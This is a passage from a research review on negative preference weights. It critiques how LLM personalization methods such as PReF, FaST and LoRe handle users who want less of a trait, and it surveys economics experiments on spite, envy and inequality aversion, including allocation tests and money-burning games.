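Other personalization methods allow negative weights without testing what they contribute. One is PReF, which Shenfeld and colleagues developed partly on simulated users with opposite views. They defined seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as a preference for verbose or concise answers, and gave each user one trait from each of two attributes. This allows 84 combinations, the same as the number of users. Twelve users therefore want long answers, twelve want short ones, and the other 60 have no assigned view on length.

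A language model played the users and made their choices. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main directions that PReF learned. It labeled one "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", a single direction for both users who prefer concise responses and users who prefer elaborate ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. They asked each volunteer to make 15 choices, estimated the volunteer's weights from them, and used the weights to personalize answers from GPT-4o. In 15 further choices, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The experiment didn't include a version with non-negative weights, so it supports personalization but not signed weights specifically.

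Lee and colleagues compared PReF with LoRe, but their results don't settle the question either. On simulated users with the most varied tastes, PReF scored higher than LoRe for users in the training data (94.4% to 89.4%) and lower for new users (81.1% to 88.6%). These differences may not come from the weights, because the two methods also learn their bases differently. Lee and colleagues also describe both methods as using simplex weights, which contradicts Shenfeld and colleagues' definition of PReF. If they ran PReF that way, their comparison didn't test signed weights.

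Signs are easier to interpret when the values have names. In *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o proposed 20 features on which a set of answers differed, and a smaller language model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The method then finds the weights that make a user's choices most probable. *FaST* defines these weights as real numbers and states no sign constraint.

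The test used eight simulated users, who cover every combination of three tastes: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. The 20 features include humour, technical jargon and "precision" (how detailed an explanation is), but not brevity, so negative weights are the natural way to describe a user who wants short, impersonal answers. After training on 50 questions, the method picked the user's favourite among four answers 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for retraining an entire language model for each user.

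A side experiment by Thonet and colleagues happened to remove the negative weights. Instead of fitting each weight, they set it to the average score, on that feature, of the answers the user had picked. Scores start at 1, so every weight was positive. A user who avoids humour might average 1.5 on that feature, and the model would still favour funnier answers for them. Accuracy dropped severely, but the lack of fitting may have contributed as much as the signs, because the weights were also calculated without the answers the user rejected.

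### Simulated users who never oppose a value

A sign constraint can't cause errors in a test where nobody has a negative weight. Several simulated populations have this property, including the one in PersonalLLM, the dataset on which both Bose and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested their methods. In PersonalLLM, ten reward models score every answer, and a simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and sum to one, which is exactly the constraint that LoRe imposes.

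| Simulated users | Can a user want less of a value? | What determines their choices |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, in tests of LoRe | No | Positive mix of ten reward models |
| Eldagla and colleagues' 60 users | Yes | Signed weights on ten concepts |
| Shenfeld and colleagues' 84 users | Yes | Language model playing assigned traits |
| Thonet and colleagues' eight users | Yes | Language model playing assigned traits |

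PersonalLLM's users also disagree less than their labels suggest. In the setting that Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models. Yet a single model shared by everyone predicted 86.4% of choices, whereas a shared direction predicted 52.2% for Eldagla and colleagues' simulated users. PersonalLLM's users probably agree more because all ten reward models are meant to recognize good answers, and each pair consists of the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. Two users who rely on different reward models will usually agree about such a pair.

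Work on images has the same gap. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated five users with weights on five image scores, including colourfulness. They acknowledge that not everyone prefers more colourful images, but gave all five users positive weights on every score. The fitted weights they report sum to one and include several exact zeros, so the fit probably excluded negative weights too. The test therefore couldn't have revealed a problem in fitting the preferences of someone who likes muted colours.

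Bai and colleagues' results for real users are more encouraging for personal weights. They studied 631 people who had chosen between many pairs of generated images, and scored the images on 50 learned dimensions. Personal weights predicted held-out choices 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurately than shared weights, depending on how much data each person had provided. For people with 31 to 60 training pairs, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.1%. Personal taste may matter more for pictures than for chatbot answers. The split into training and test data may also have helped. Eldagla and colleagues kept whole conversation turns together, while Bai and colleagues held out individual pairs, which may have shared prompts or images with the training data.

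Bai and colleagues don't say how many of the real users' weights were negative. They trained every dimension to score generally preferred images higher, so a negative weight would often mean that a person wants less of something most people like. Some negative weights would only correct for overlap between dimensions, as ArmoRM's verbosity subtraction does. Refitting the same users' weights under the same penalty, but requiring them to be non-negative, would show how much of the gain depends on allowing negative weights.

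## Allocation experiments that estimate the weight people put on others' payoffs

Economists who study generosity and spite design every choice to reveal the sign of a weight, so they can measure it more directly than researchers who work with chatbot conversations. In an allocation experiment, a participant picks between ways of dividing real money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. The only two values are the participant's own payoff and the stranger's, and each value's score is the amount of money that person receives. The choices reveal the participant's *distributional preferences*, meaning preferences about how to divide money between oneself and others.

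Almost everyone wants more money for themselves, but whether they want less for a stranger depends heavily on which of the two has more. In large samples of the general public, about 30% to 80% of people put a negative weight on the stranger's payoff in at least one situation, usually when the stranger is richer. Far fewer do so when the stranger is poorer.

### Separate weights for being behind and being ahead

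The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known model of such preferences in 1999. If a person receives x and the other person receives y, the person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α says how much the person dislikes having less than the other, and β how much they dislike having more. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter of earlier sections.) Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, so the formula splits into two weighted sums:

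- When the person is behind, U = (1 + α)x − αy.
- When the person is ahead, U = (1 − β)x + βy.

The weight on the other's payoff is therefore −α when behind and +β when ahead. Fehr and Charness (2023) explain in their review *Social Preferences* that the model assumes people dislike both kinds of inequality. Its sign constraints therefore differ by situation, and the weight cannot be positive when behind or negative when ahead. The model leaves out anyone who wants a richer person to have more at their own expense or a poorer person to have less. Requiring β to be zero or more excludes people who enjoy being ahead.

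Suppose a participant chooses between 10 for each person and 10 for themselves but 6 for the stranger. The equal split has a utility of 10 whatever β is. For a participant with β = 0.2, the unequal split has a utility of 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2, so they prefer equality. For one with β = −0.2, it has a utility of 10.8, so they prefer to leave the stranger with less. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first participant has a 69% chance of choosing the equal split and the second has a 31% chance. A model that requires β to be zero or more cannot predict a chance below 50% for the second participant.

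In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) gave this choice and five others to 1,500 online participants, always with (10, 10) as the alternative. The table shows the model's predictions for two people who both have α = 0.2 but differ in β.

| Unequal option (self, other) | Choice with β = 0.2 | Choice with β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | Equal | Unequal |
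| (16, 4) | Unequal | Unequal |
| (10, 18) | Equal | Equal |
| (11, 19) | Equal | Equal |
| (12, 4) | Unequal | Unequal |
| (8, 16) | Equal | Equal |

The two people differ only on (10, 6). In the other five choices, wanting money for oneself or disliking being behind leads to the same answer as spite. Because of this overlap, Persson and Tinghög's two methods would classify the person with β = 0.2 differently. One method finds the values of α and β that fit all of a participant's choices, and it classes this person as egalitarian. The other counts someone as spiteful if at least two-thirds of their choices are consistent with spite. Five of this person's six choices are, so it would count them as both spiteful and egalitarian.

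### What Charness and Rabin and Levine assume about signs

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a rival model in 2002, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off:

U = (1 − λ)x + λ[δ × min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)]

The number λ says how much a person cares about the group's welfare, and δ how far that welfare depends on the poorer person. Both lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying out and rescaling so that the weights sum to one gives these weights on the other's payoff:

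- When behind, λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)).
- When ahead, λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)).

With λ = δ = 0.5, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. Neither can ever be negative, so the model excludes both people who resent a richer person and people who enjoy being ahead. Yet Fehr and Charness report that in one of Charness and Rabin's own experiments, 31% of students chose 400 for each person over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other. The choice cost them nothing, so some may have been indifferent, but the model cannot explain it as a preference. When students had to give up 25 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750, half did so.

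Charness and Rabin also used a more general formula that lets the signs vary. *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2013) lists their study among those that allow for competitive people, who want others to have less whether they themselves are ahead or behind. The sign constraint therefore applies to their theory of social welfare, but not to everything they estimated.

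David Levine's 1998 model allows the weight on another person's payoff to be positive or negative. As Kerschbamer describes it, people range from altruistic to spiteful, and they also put a more positive weight on the payoff of someone they think is altruistic and a more negative weight on the payoff of someone they think is spiteful. The same participant could therefore want one stranger to get more money and another to get less.

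| Model | Weight on the other's payoff when behind | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Zero or negative | Zero or positive |
| Charness and Rabin's social welfare model | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Levine | Either sign, depending on both people | Either sign, depending on both people |

### The Equality Equivalence Test

Kerschbamer's *Equality Equivalence Test* measures whether each participant puts a positive or negative weight on a stranger's payoff, without assuming the sign in advance. It measures the sign separately for when the stranger gets more than the participant and when the stranger gets less. Each question offers a choice between an equal split, say (10, 10), and an unequal one. In one list of questions, the unequal option gives the stranger a fixed higher amount, say 13, while the participant's own amount rises in steps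 from 8 to 12. In the other list, the stranger's amount is always 7 and the participant's again rises from 8 to 12.

A selfish participant takes the unequal option whenever it pays them more than 10. Departures from this pattern reveal the signs:

- Someone who takes (9, 13) gives up 1 to add 3 to the stranger's payoff, so their weight when behind is positive.
- Someone who refuses (11, 13) gives up 1 to prevent the stranger from gaining 3, so their weight when behind is negative.
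- Someone who refuses (11, 7) gives up 1 to spare the stranger a loss of 3, so their weight when ahead is positive.
- Someone who takes (9, 7) gives up 1 to cost the stranger 3, so their weight when ahead is negative.

The point at which a participant switches also shows how strong the preference is. The test locates the line of allocations that the participant likes exactly as much as (10, 10) and shows whether it slopes up or down on each side of equality. With three possible signs in each situation, there are nine types.

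| | Negative when ahead | Zero when ahead | Positive when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative when behind** | Spiteful | Envious | Inequality averse |
| **Zero when behind** | Kick-down | Selfish | Maximin (helps the poorer person) |
| **Positive when behind** | Equality averse | Kiss-up | Altruistic |

In this scheme, a spiteful person wants others to have less, whether they are richer or poorer. Someone who wants less only for richer people is envious or inequality averse. The test cannot prove that a weight is exactly zero, because a selfish participant has no reason to choose between (10, 7) and (10, 10) when both give them 10, and may tick whichever box comes first. Kerschbamer notes that smaller steps make the classification as precise as one likes.

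The test doesn't require preferences to be weighted sums, as in the models above, but it does assume that everyone prefers an equal raise for both people to no raise. In a weighted sum, this means the weights on the two payoffs add up to more than zero, so economists can rescale them to sum to one even if one is negative. They couldn't do this for the earlier user who disliked length, because that user's weights summed to −1. The assumption excludes only extreme spite, such as turning down a dollar to stop a stranger from getting one too.

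### How many people are spiteful

Kerschbamer (2015) reports that fewer than 7% of participants made choices consistent with spite, and that about 95% were at least as kind to the other person when ahead in payoff as when behind. Fehr and Charness collected results from this and later uses of the test, and grouped envious people, spiteful people and the rare kick-down type into one category.

| Sample | People | Envious or spiteful | Inequality averse |
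|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Austria (Kerschbamer) | 92 | 3.2% | 11.9% |
| Students, Poland | 101 | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Students, Austria | 132 | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Students, Austria | 195 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Students, Germany | 280 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| General public, Denmark | 885 | 8.6% | 23.2% |
| General public, United States | 1,000 | 8.3% | 41.9% |
| General public, Germany, 2016 | 2,794 | 14.0% | 64.8% |
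| General public, Germany, 2018 | 2,583 | 11.0% | 67.8% |

Because envious people have a weight of zero when they are ahead, the share who want less for a poorer person is probably lower than the third column suggests. The last two columns together include everyone in these categories with a negative weight in at least one situation, which is 11% to 22% of students and 32% to 79% of the general public. A model that forbids negative weights on others' income would therefore misdescribe a much larger share of the general public than of students.

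The large shares of inequality-averse people should be treated with some caution because every question includes an equal split. This may draw attention to equality, and a participant who ticked the equal split every time without thinking would look inequality averse. In the *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (2025), which accompanies the published review, Fehr and Charness cite the Polish study as evidence against a serious bias, since its results held up when the fixed option was not an equal split. Up to 58% of the students were classified as selfish, which also suggests that the test doesn't force people towards equality.

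Other experiments have missed negative weights because of the choices they offered. In a series of studies by Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and others, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger, who could gain only if the participant lost. Someone who wants the stranger to have less then keeps the money, as a selfish person does. The formula the researchers fitted to the choices also ruled out negative weights. When James Andreoni and John Miller let 34 students reduce both their own payoff and another person's to lessen their own disadvantage, eight did so.

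The samples in the table also come only from Europe and the United States. Spite may be more common elsewhere or within particular groups. An earlier experiment in India found signs of spite more often among members of higher castes.

### Three types among Zurich students

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated how strongly people hold these preferences and how stable they are over time, which counting signs doesn't show. They recruited 200 students in Zurich, of whom 174 returned three months later. After dropping 14 whose choices were too inconsistent to interpret, they analysed 160.

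In each session, each student made 117 choices between two allocations. In 39 of them, the other person had done nothing beforehand. Bruhin and colleagues varied how much it cost to raise or lower the other person's payoff, which let them estimate the weight students put on that payoff when they were behind and when they were ahead. In the other 78, the student learned that the other person had first given up a different allocation, an act that was either kind or unkind. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much kindness and unkindness changed the weights.

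Bruhin and colleagues then fitted a *finite mixture model*, which assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights and degree of consistency. They estimated the weights and size of each type, along with the probability that each student belongs to it. A model with three types gave the clearest assignment of students.

| Type | Share, February and May | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead |
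|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41%, 36% | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.46, 0.49 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47%, 54% | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.10 |
| Behindness averse | 12%, 10% | −0.44, −0.33 | −0.15, −0.05 |

The *behindness-averse* students would pay to lower the payoff of someone richer. When they were ahead, the estimated weight they put on the other person's payoff was slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They are therefore closer to envious than to spiteful in Kerschbamer's scheme.

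Bruhin and colleagues say that these students would spend 78 cents to cut a richer person's payoff by a dollar, which overstates how strongly the students feel. They put a weight of −0.44 on the other person's payoff and therefore 1.44 on their own, so they would pay at most 0.44 / 1.44, or about 30 cents. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figure of 86 cents for what a strong altruist who is ahead would pay to give someone a dollar.

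The behindness-averse type was also the least stable. Of the students assigned to it in May, 56.5% had belonged to it in February, compared with 84% for the strong altruists. Its members also made the least consistent choices. So about 10% of the students seem to belong to this type at any given time, but its membership changes.

Fitting a single set of weights to all 160 students hides this group completely. The average weights were positive, at 0.08 when behind and 0.26 when ahead, although up to 20% of students paid to lower the other's payoff in some choices. Under those weights, such choices can only be mistakes. The model allowed negative weights, but that doesn't help if it also assumes that everyone is alike. Two types weren't enough either, because both had positive weights in both situations.

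### How clustering absorbs a small group

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 348 took part only in 2017, 916 only in 2020 and 467 in both years. Treating the two rounds of the last group separately gave four data sets, and the same three types appeared in each:

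- Inequality-averse people made up 45% to 53%. They usually equalized payoffs, even when this meant paying to lower the payoff of someone richer.
- Altruistic people made up 30% to 42%. They paid to help someone poorer but not to bring down someone richer.
- Mainly selfish people made up 10% to 24%.

No spiteful type appeared, nor did the behindness-averse type found among the Zurich students. The difference in participants probably explains much of this. *The Missing Type* (2024) compared students with the general public and again found the inequality-averse type only among the public. The choices also differed, since Bruhin and colleagues never offered their students an equal split. They acknowledge that the student sample and the lack of an equal split may both have hidden inequality aversion.

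The Swiss sample may have contained spiteful people even though the analysis found no spiteful type. Each participant chose one of seven allocations on each of 12 lines. On some lines, participants had to give up money to raise the stranger's payoff, and on others, they had to give up money to lower it. Fehr and colleagues described each participant by 12 numbers, one per line, with 1 for the allocation that paid the participant most, 0 for the one that paid them least, and 0.5 for an equal split.

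Their clustering algorithm starts with everyone in one type, represented by the average profile. It then goes through the participants one by one. If a person's squared distance from every type's average exceeds a chosen threshold, that person starts a new type, and otherwise they join the nearest one. The algorithm then recalculates the averages and repeats the process. In effect, it tries to minimize

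total cost = sum of squared distances + threshold × number of types

In a simplified example, helping a stranger costs money on six lines and harming the stranger costs money on another six. The selfish type scores 1 on all 12 lines, and the inequality-averse type scores 0.5 on all of them. A spiteful person also scores 1 on the helping lines, because keeping the money leaves the stranger with the least. On the harming lines, they score 0 where harm is cheap and 1 where it is too expensive.

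If this person finds harm cheap enough to choose on two lines, their squared distance is 2 from the selfish type and 3 from the inequality-averse type, so they join the selfish type. A more spiteful person, who pays to do harm on four lines, has a squared distance of 4 from the selfish type and 3 from the inequality-averse type, so they join the inequality-averse type. Neither forms a new type if the threshold is above 3. Fehr and Charness describe the same outcome in the real data, where spiteful people ended up in the selfish or the inequality-averse group because they were few and their choices were scattered.

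Fehr and colleagues also tried lower thresholds, but kept three types because in three of the four data sets the fourth and fifth contained fewer than 2% of participants and had no clear interpretation. This was sensible for predicting the population as a whole. The three types predicted 66.5% to 72.5% of choices in new situations exactly, and separate weights for every person did no better, at 67.9% to 70.4%. But overall accuracy depends little on how well a model predicts a small group. The Equality Equivalence Test classifies each person without needing others like them, so it is better suited to counting a scattered minority.

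### When the sign depends on the situation

Competition, like being ahead or behind, can change the sign of the weight a person puts on another's payoff. Fehr and Charness cite a review by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, which combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. When only one person made a decision, the average weight on the other's payoff was −0.27 when behind and 0.39 when ahead. In games where both people made decisions and could see each other as opponents, the averages were −0.73 and 0.21. Competition seems to make people more hostile to a richer partner and less generous to a poorer one.

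Kindness can make people share more than their estimated weights predict. Bruhin and colleagues had their students play a game in which another player could trust them with a larger sum. The student could then keep 1,200 and leave the other with nothing, or give up part of it so that the other received 900. The behindness-averse students had shown no concern for poorer people, so the model predicted that they would keep everything, but when sharing cost little, they shared almost as often as the moderate altruists. The altruists' estimated weights stayed positive even after unkind treatment, yet to the researchers' surprise, they paid to punish someone who had taken 900 and left them 300 instead of choosing 600 each.

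A person's idea of fairness also determines what counts as being ahead. Suppose two people jointly produce 100, and the one who produced 70 receives 60. If this person believes in equal shares, they have 10 too much and may want more for the other. If they believe people should keep what they produce, they have 10 too little and may want the other to have less. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, about 44% of participants favoured equal shares and 18% favoured keeping what one produced. Most of the rest wanted to divide the money in proportion to what each person had invested, regardless of luck in the returns. Two participants who care equally about fairness could therefore put weights of opposite sign on the other person's payoff in the same situation.

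A model that allows negative weights may still misrepresent people if it fits only one weight per person. Suppose someone puts a weight of −0.3 on the other person's payoff when behind and 0.3 when ahead. If half of their recorded choices come from each situation, and the options differ only in the other's payoff by similar amounts, the best single weight is zero, so the model would represent them as indifferent even though they have clear views. If most of the choices came from being behind, the model would represent them as hostile to everyone.

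| Weights allowed per person | Types in Kerschbamer's scheme that the model can represent |
|---|---|
| One non-negative weight | Selfish, altruistic |
| One signed weight | Selfish, altruistic, spiteful |
| Separate signed weights for being behind and ahead | All nine |

The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows how to make this change and still use a weighted sum. Its three scores are one's own payoff, how far one is behind and how far one is ahead, with weights 1, −α and −β. Removing the restrictions on α and β allows every combination of signs. The same approach works for other values if the data record the circumstance that matters. For example, a chatbot user could have separate weights on length for hard and easy questions. This adds a number to estimate for each person and value, so it is useful only where the sign is likely to change. The sign clearly does change for other people's income,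 where a single weight per person, even a signed one, would misdescribe the inequality-averse half of the Swiss sample.

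## Experiments in which people can destroy others' money

In an allocation experiment, participants can harm a stranger only by choosing one division of money over another. Economists have also run experiments in which participants can directly destroy part of another person's money without gaining anything themselves. The share who do so ranges from zero to more than three-quarters, depending on the rules. Many participants destroy money because they expect their partner to do the same, so a destructive act doesn't by itself show that someone puts a negative weight on other people's payoffs.

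What an act can reveal depends partly on its price. Suppose a participant can pay c to destroy d of another person's money, and let w₁ and w₂ be the participant's weights on their own payoff and the other's. Destroying the money changes the participant's reward by

−w₁c − w₂d

If w₁ is positive, this is above zero only when w₂ is below −(c/d)w₁. If w₁ is 1, for example, someone who pays 25 cents to destroy a dollar must have a weight below −0.25 on the other person's payoff. When destruction is free, any negative weight is enough, and a selfish person, whose weight is zero, is indifferent.

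### Paying to burn undeserved money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001) introduced the *money-burning game* in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* They brought 116 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at Warwick in groups of four. The participants first won money by betting. Two people in each group got more money to bet with and a large gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone then decided, once and anonymously, how much of the others' money to destroy, at a price of between 2% and 25% of the amount destroyed.

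Most participants (62.5%) burned some money, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. Confusion explains little of this, since the share hardly changed when Zizzo and Oswald left out ten people who seemed not to have understood the rules. Among the rest, 58% of those who had heard an extra spoken explanation burned money, compared with 67% of those who hadn't.

The price made no detectable difference to how many people burned money, although they burned less at the highest price. A model with fixed weights doesn't easily explain this. If w₁ is 1, raising the price from 0.02 to 0.25 should stop everyone whose weight on the other's payoff lies between −0.02 and −0.25. Either few people had weights in that range, or many were responding to something besides the payoffs.

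In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, participants who had not received a gift burned gift money more readily than money won by betting, which suggests that they objected to the unfair procedure as well as to being poorer. Those who had received a gift burned betting winnings more readily. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that many of them expected others to burn their money and retaliated in advance. One wrote of expecting to be "fried" by the other players and therefore frying them first. Jeon and Mago (2026) report in their review *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* that participants burned less and responded more to the price of burning in a later version by Zizzo, where they ran no risk of losing money to others.

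### Hiding who did the harm

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) describe the *joy-of-destruction game*, which leaves out the unfair gifts. They put 40 students at Tilburg University into fixed, anonymous pairs and paid them to rate magazine advertisements. Partners had the same expected earnings. After each of eight to ten rounds, students could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's pay at no cost to themselves.

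In the open version, the partner could see how much the student had destroyed, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, a random draw could also destroy part of each student's pay, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible, and the rate rose to 39.4%. Students who had earned less didn't destroy more, which counts against envy as the motive. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the harm to a pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledge that students may have expected their partners to destroy money too. The sample was small, with 20 pairs across the two versions.

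In a one-round version by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, participants paid a fifth of the amount they destroyed. According to Jeon and Mago, 25.8% of participants destroyed money when they could hide what they had done, and 10% did when they couldn't.

People can also become more willing to harm a stranger when a group hides who did it. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) let 795 Slovak students pay a small amount to reduce a stranger's earnings. Only 4% did so when deciding alone. The share was 13% when three students each made a choice and a random draw picked one of the three without revealing whose it was. It was 7% when group members could see each other's choices, and 2% when they had to discuss the matter and agree. The difference between the first two conditions also appeared among 4,243 Slovak adults. A preference model could represent this by adding a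 value for how easily others can trace the harm to the person, with a negative weight for most people.

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) let people reduce others' earnings without losing money or revealing their spite. They had 48 students at Maastricht University bid in 16 auctions, in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. After a first round of bids, everyone learned the highest one. A student who was behind could then bid just below it, which raised the winner's price without any risk of winning. The student could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, and the winner couldn't tell whether the bid was spiteful or competitive.

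Mill and Morgan (2021), in *The cost of a divided America*, say that 34% of the choices in this experiment were spiteful and 15% did the greatest possible harm. These seem to be shares of all 768 final bids. The student stayed below the leading bid in only 383 of them, so students apparently took about two-thirds of their chances to do harm. Some may have been raising their bids to what the item was worth to them, but Kimbrough and Reiss found that neither those values nor the fixed prices explained the bids.

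In nearly 70% of the cases where students could do harm, they did either none or about as much as possible. A weighted sum predicts this pattern because, when harm is free, someone with a negative weight on the winner's payoff gets the highest reward from doing the most harm, even if the weight is tiny. The choices therefore fit a model that allows negative weights, but they don't show how strongly these students wanted others to have less.

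### Harm in expectation of harm

The clearest test for retaliation is to let only one person do harm. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and Thomas de Haan in which players built up earnings and could pay to "deactivate" a partner, which destroyed the partner's earnings and left them unable to strike back. When both players had this power, the destruction rate was 77.8%, but when only one had it, nobody used it. In a simpler game by Dora Simunovic and colleagues, about half of players attacked when both could, and 4% did when only one could. When players could also defend themselves, most of those who had struck first chose defence instead.

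Harm was more common in other one-sided games. The rate was 15.5% in one study and about 11% in another, so fear of the partner doesn't explain all of it.

In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) sorted 300 Czech and Slovak students by motive. The students could destroy half of a partner's 60 crowns for free. They first played the usual game, in which both partners decide at once. They then said what they would do if their partner had destroyed money and if their partner hadn't. In a separate decision, they had 30 crowns and could destroy half of the 60 crowns belonging to someone who had no decision to make.

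| Type | Destroys if the partner did | Destroys if the partner didn't | Destroys an inactive richer person's money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

Only 2% of students fitted none of these types. If all the students had answered at random, about half would have fitted none, because four of the eight possible patterns of three yes-or-no answers match no type. Most students therefore chose with some care, but one or two of the five "spiteful" students could have answered at random and happened to say yes three times.

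The "nice" group is harder to interpret because harm was free, so selfish students who left things alone would also belong to it. The large reciprocal group may also be somewhat inflated. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* and found that people do more harm when asked in advance how they would respond to each possible action, as these students were.

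Reciprocal people start to put a negative weight on their partner's payoff when they expect harm, much as in Levine's model of altruism and spite. A model fitted only to the usual game could easily misclassify them as spiteful.

Staněk and colleagues also compared open and hidden versions and found no significant difference. Their experiment had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. However, Karakostas and colleagues found that across the pooled studies, people harm others less often when they are observed, so hiding responsibility probably matters only in some settings.

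### Offering kindness and changing the wording

Participants in most of these games can only harm others or do nothing. Some may choose harm out of boredom or curiosity, or because they think the experimenter expects them to do something. Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell significantly when Julia Müller and colleagues gave participants another activity alongside the game. Describing the money as the group's common property reduced destruction almost to zero.

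In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) let 346 online participants spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times the amount spent. The partner could not respond, and was in fact a computer program. Of the participants, 66.5% raised the score, 25.1% left it alone and 8.4% lowered it. Most had first read a made-up report about what earlier players had done. Those told that others had been spiteful were less generous than those told that others had been kind, but still mostly kind.

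Even 8.4% may be too high. When Watson and colleagues asked participants what they had done, only nine of the 16 spiteful participants who replied correctly said that they had lowered the score. The others may have been confused or embarrassed. But the researchers also called the other person a "partner" and began with a game about trust, which may have encouraged kindness. Doing harm also cost participants a third of the damage they caused, so the low rate can't be due to the kind option alone.

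Bauer and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a kind option. They ran the standard game with one sample of Slovak adults and a version that included a kind option with another sample of 3,349. Destruction was generally lower in the second version, but the other person was also passive in that version, so participants had no reason to retaliate in advance.

*Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* (Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen, 2011) worded a choice between the same two outcomes in two ways. Half of the 318 participants in Rennes made decisions that affected the other half, who couldn't respond. In one version, the decision maker could pay 10 points to destroy 50 of the other person's. In the other, they could create 50 points for the other person and 10 for themselves, and refusing counted as harm. Decision makers chose the harmful outcome about equally often, in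 25.2% of decisions about destroying money and 24.0% of decisions about creating it. Harming the other person required action in the first version and inaction in the second, so people weren't simply accepting the default or looking for something to do.

The wording did affect whether people did more harm when ahead or when behind. If the choice was described as destroying money, they destroyed it more often when they were ahead than when they were behind, and in a third or more of decisions when they were far ahead. If it was described as creating money, they refused more often when they were behind. The second pattern is closer to the results of allocation experiments, in which nearly everyone is at least as kind when ahead as when behind. Separate weights for being ahead and behind may therefore depend on how the experimenter describes the choice.

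### Rivals and generous strangers

People can do more harm to a rival even when the decision has nothing to do with their dispute. Mill and Morgan recruited 3,535 Americans online between 2016 and 2021 and told most of them whether their anonymous "opponent" had voted for Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in 2016. Each participant chose from three rows of nine allocations. In one row, participants received 100 points whatever they chose and could give the other person between 85 and 100. In another, lowering the other person's payoff from 100 to 70 cost the participant 20 points. The computer carried out only one of the two people's decisions.

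In at least one row, 41% of participants took something from a voter on their own side and 47% took something from a voter on the other side. Clinton voters accounted for the difference, as 35% of them harmed a fellow Clinton voter and 47% harmed a Trump voter. Trump voters were more spiteful overall but treated both sides about equally.

The levels of spite are hard to interpret because only one of the nine options in each row was harmless, so someone clicking at random would count as spiteful more than 99% of the time. Mill and Morgan excluded people who failed questions about the task, but some careless participants may have remained. The stakes were also tiny, since participants could destroy at most about six cents. The gap between Clinton voters' treatment of the two sides is better evidence, because carelessness should affect both about equally. In a side experiment, Mill and Morgan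 nudged some participants towards spite and others away from it, but neither nudge changed behaviour significantly. Mill and Morgan can't rule out that Clinton voters expected Trump voters to be spiteful and retaliated in advance.

Jeon and Mago describe a one-sided game by Subhasish Chowdhury and colleagues that avoids that problem. Among more than 400 Americans, 11.5% destroyed a stranger's income when they knew nothing about the person. Revealing the person's politics increased destruction by supporters of both parties, especially Democrats. In the study by Simunovic and colleagues, arbitrary groups formed in the laboratory had no such effect.

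Competition for resources matters too. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues studied herders in southern Namibia who had similar cultures but lived on land of different quality. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of the herders from areas with worse land paid to destroy another herder's money, compared with 23.3% of those from areas with better land.

People who want a bigger lead over a rival may not care about harm as such, but a weighted sum can't tell the difference. Mill and Morgan describe spite as a concern for the gap between one's own payoff x and the other's payoff y. If σ is the strength of that concern and people value money in proportion to its amount, the reward is

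x + σ(x − y) = (1 + σ)x − σy

This is the same as a negative weight on the other person's payoff. Staněk and colleagues likewise group people who want to harm others with people who want to do better than others, as a single spiteful type.

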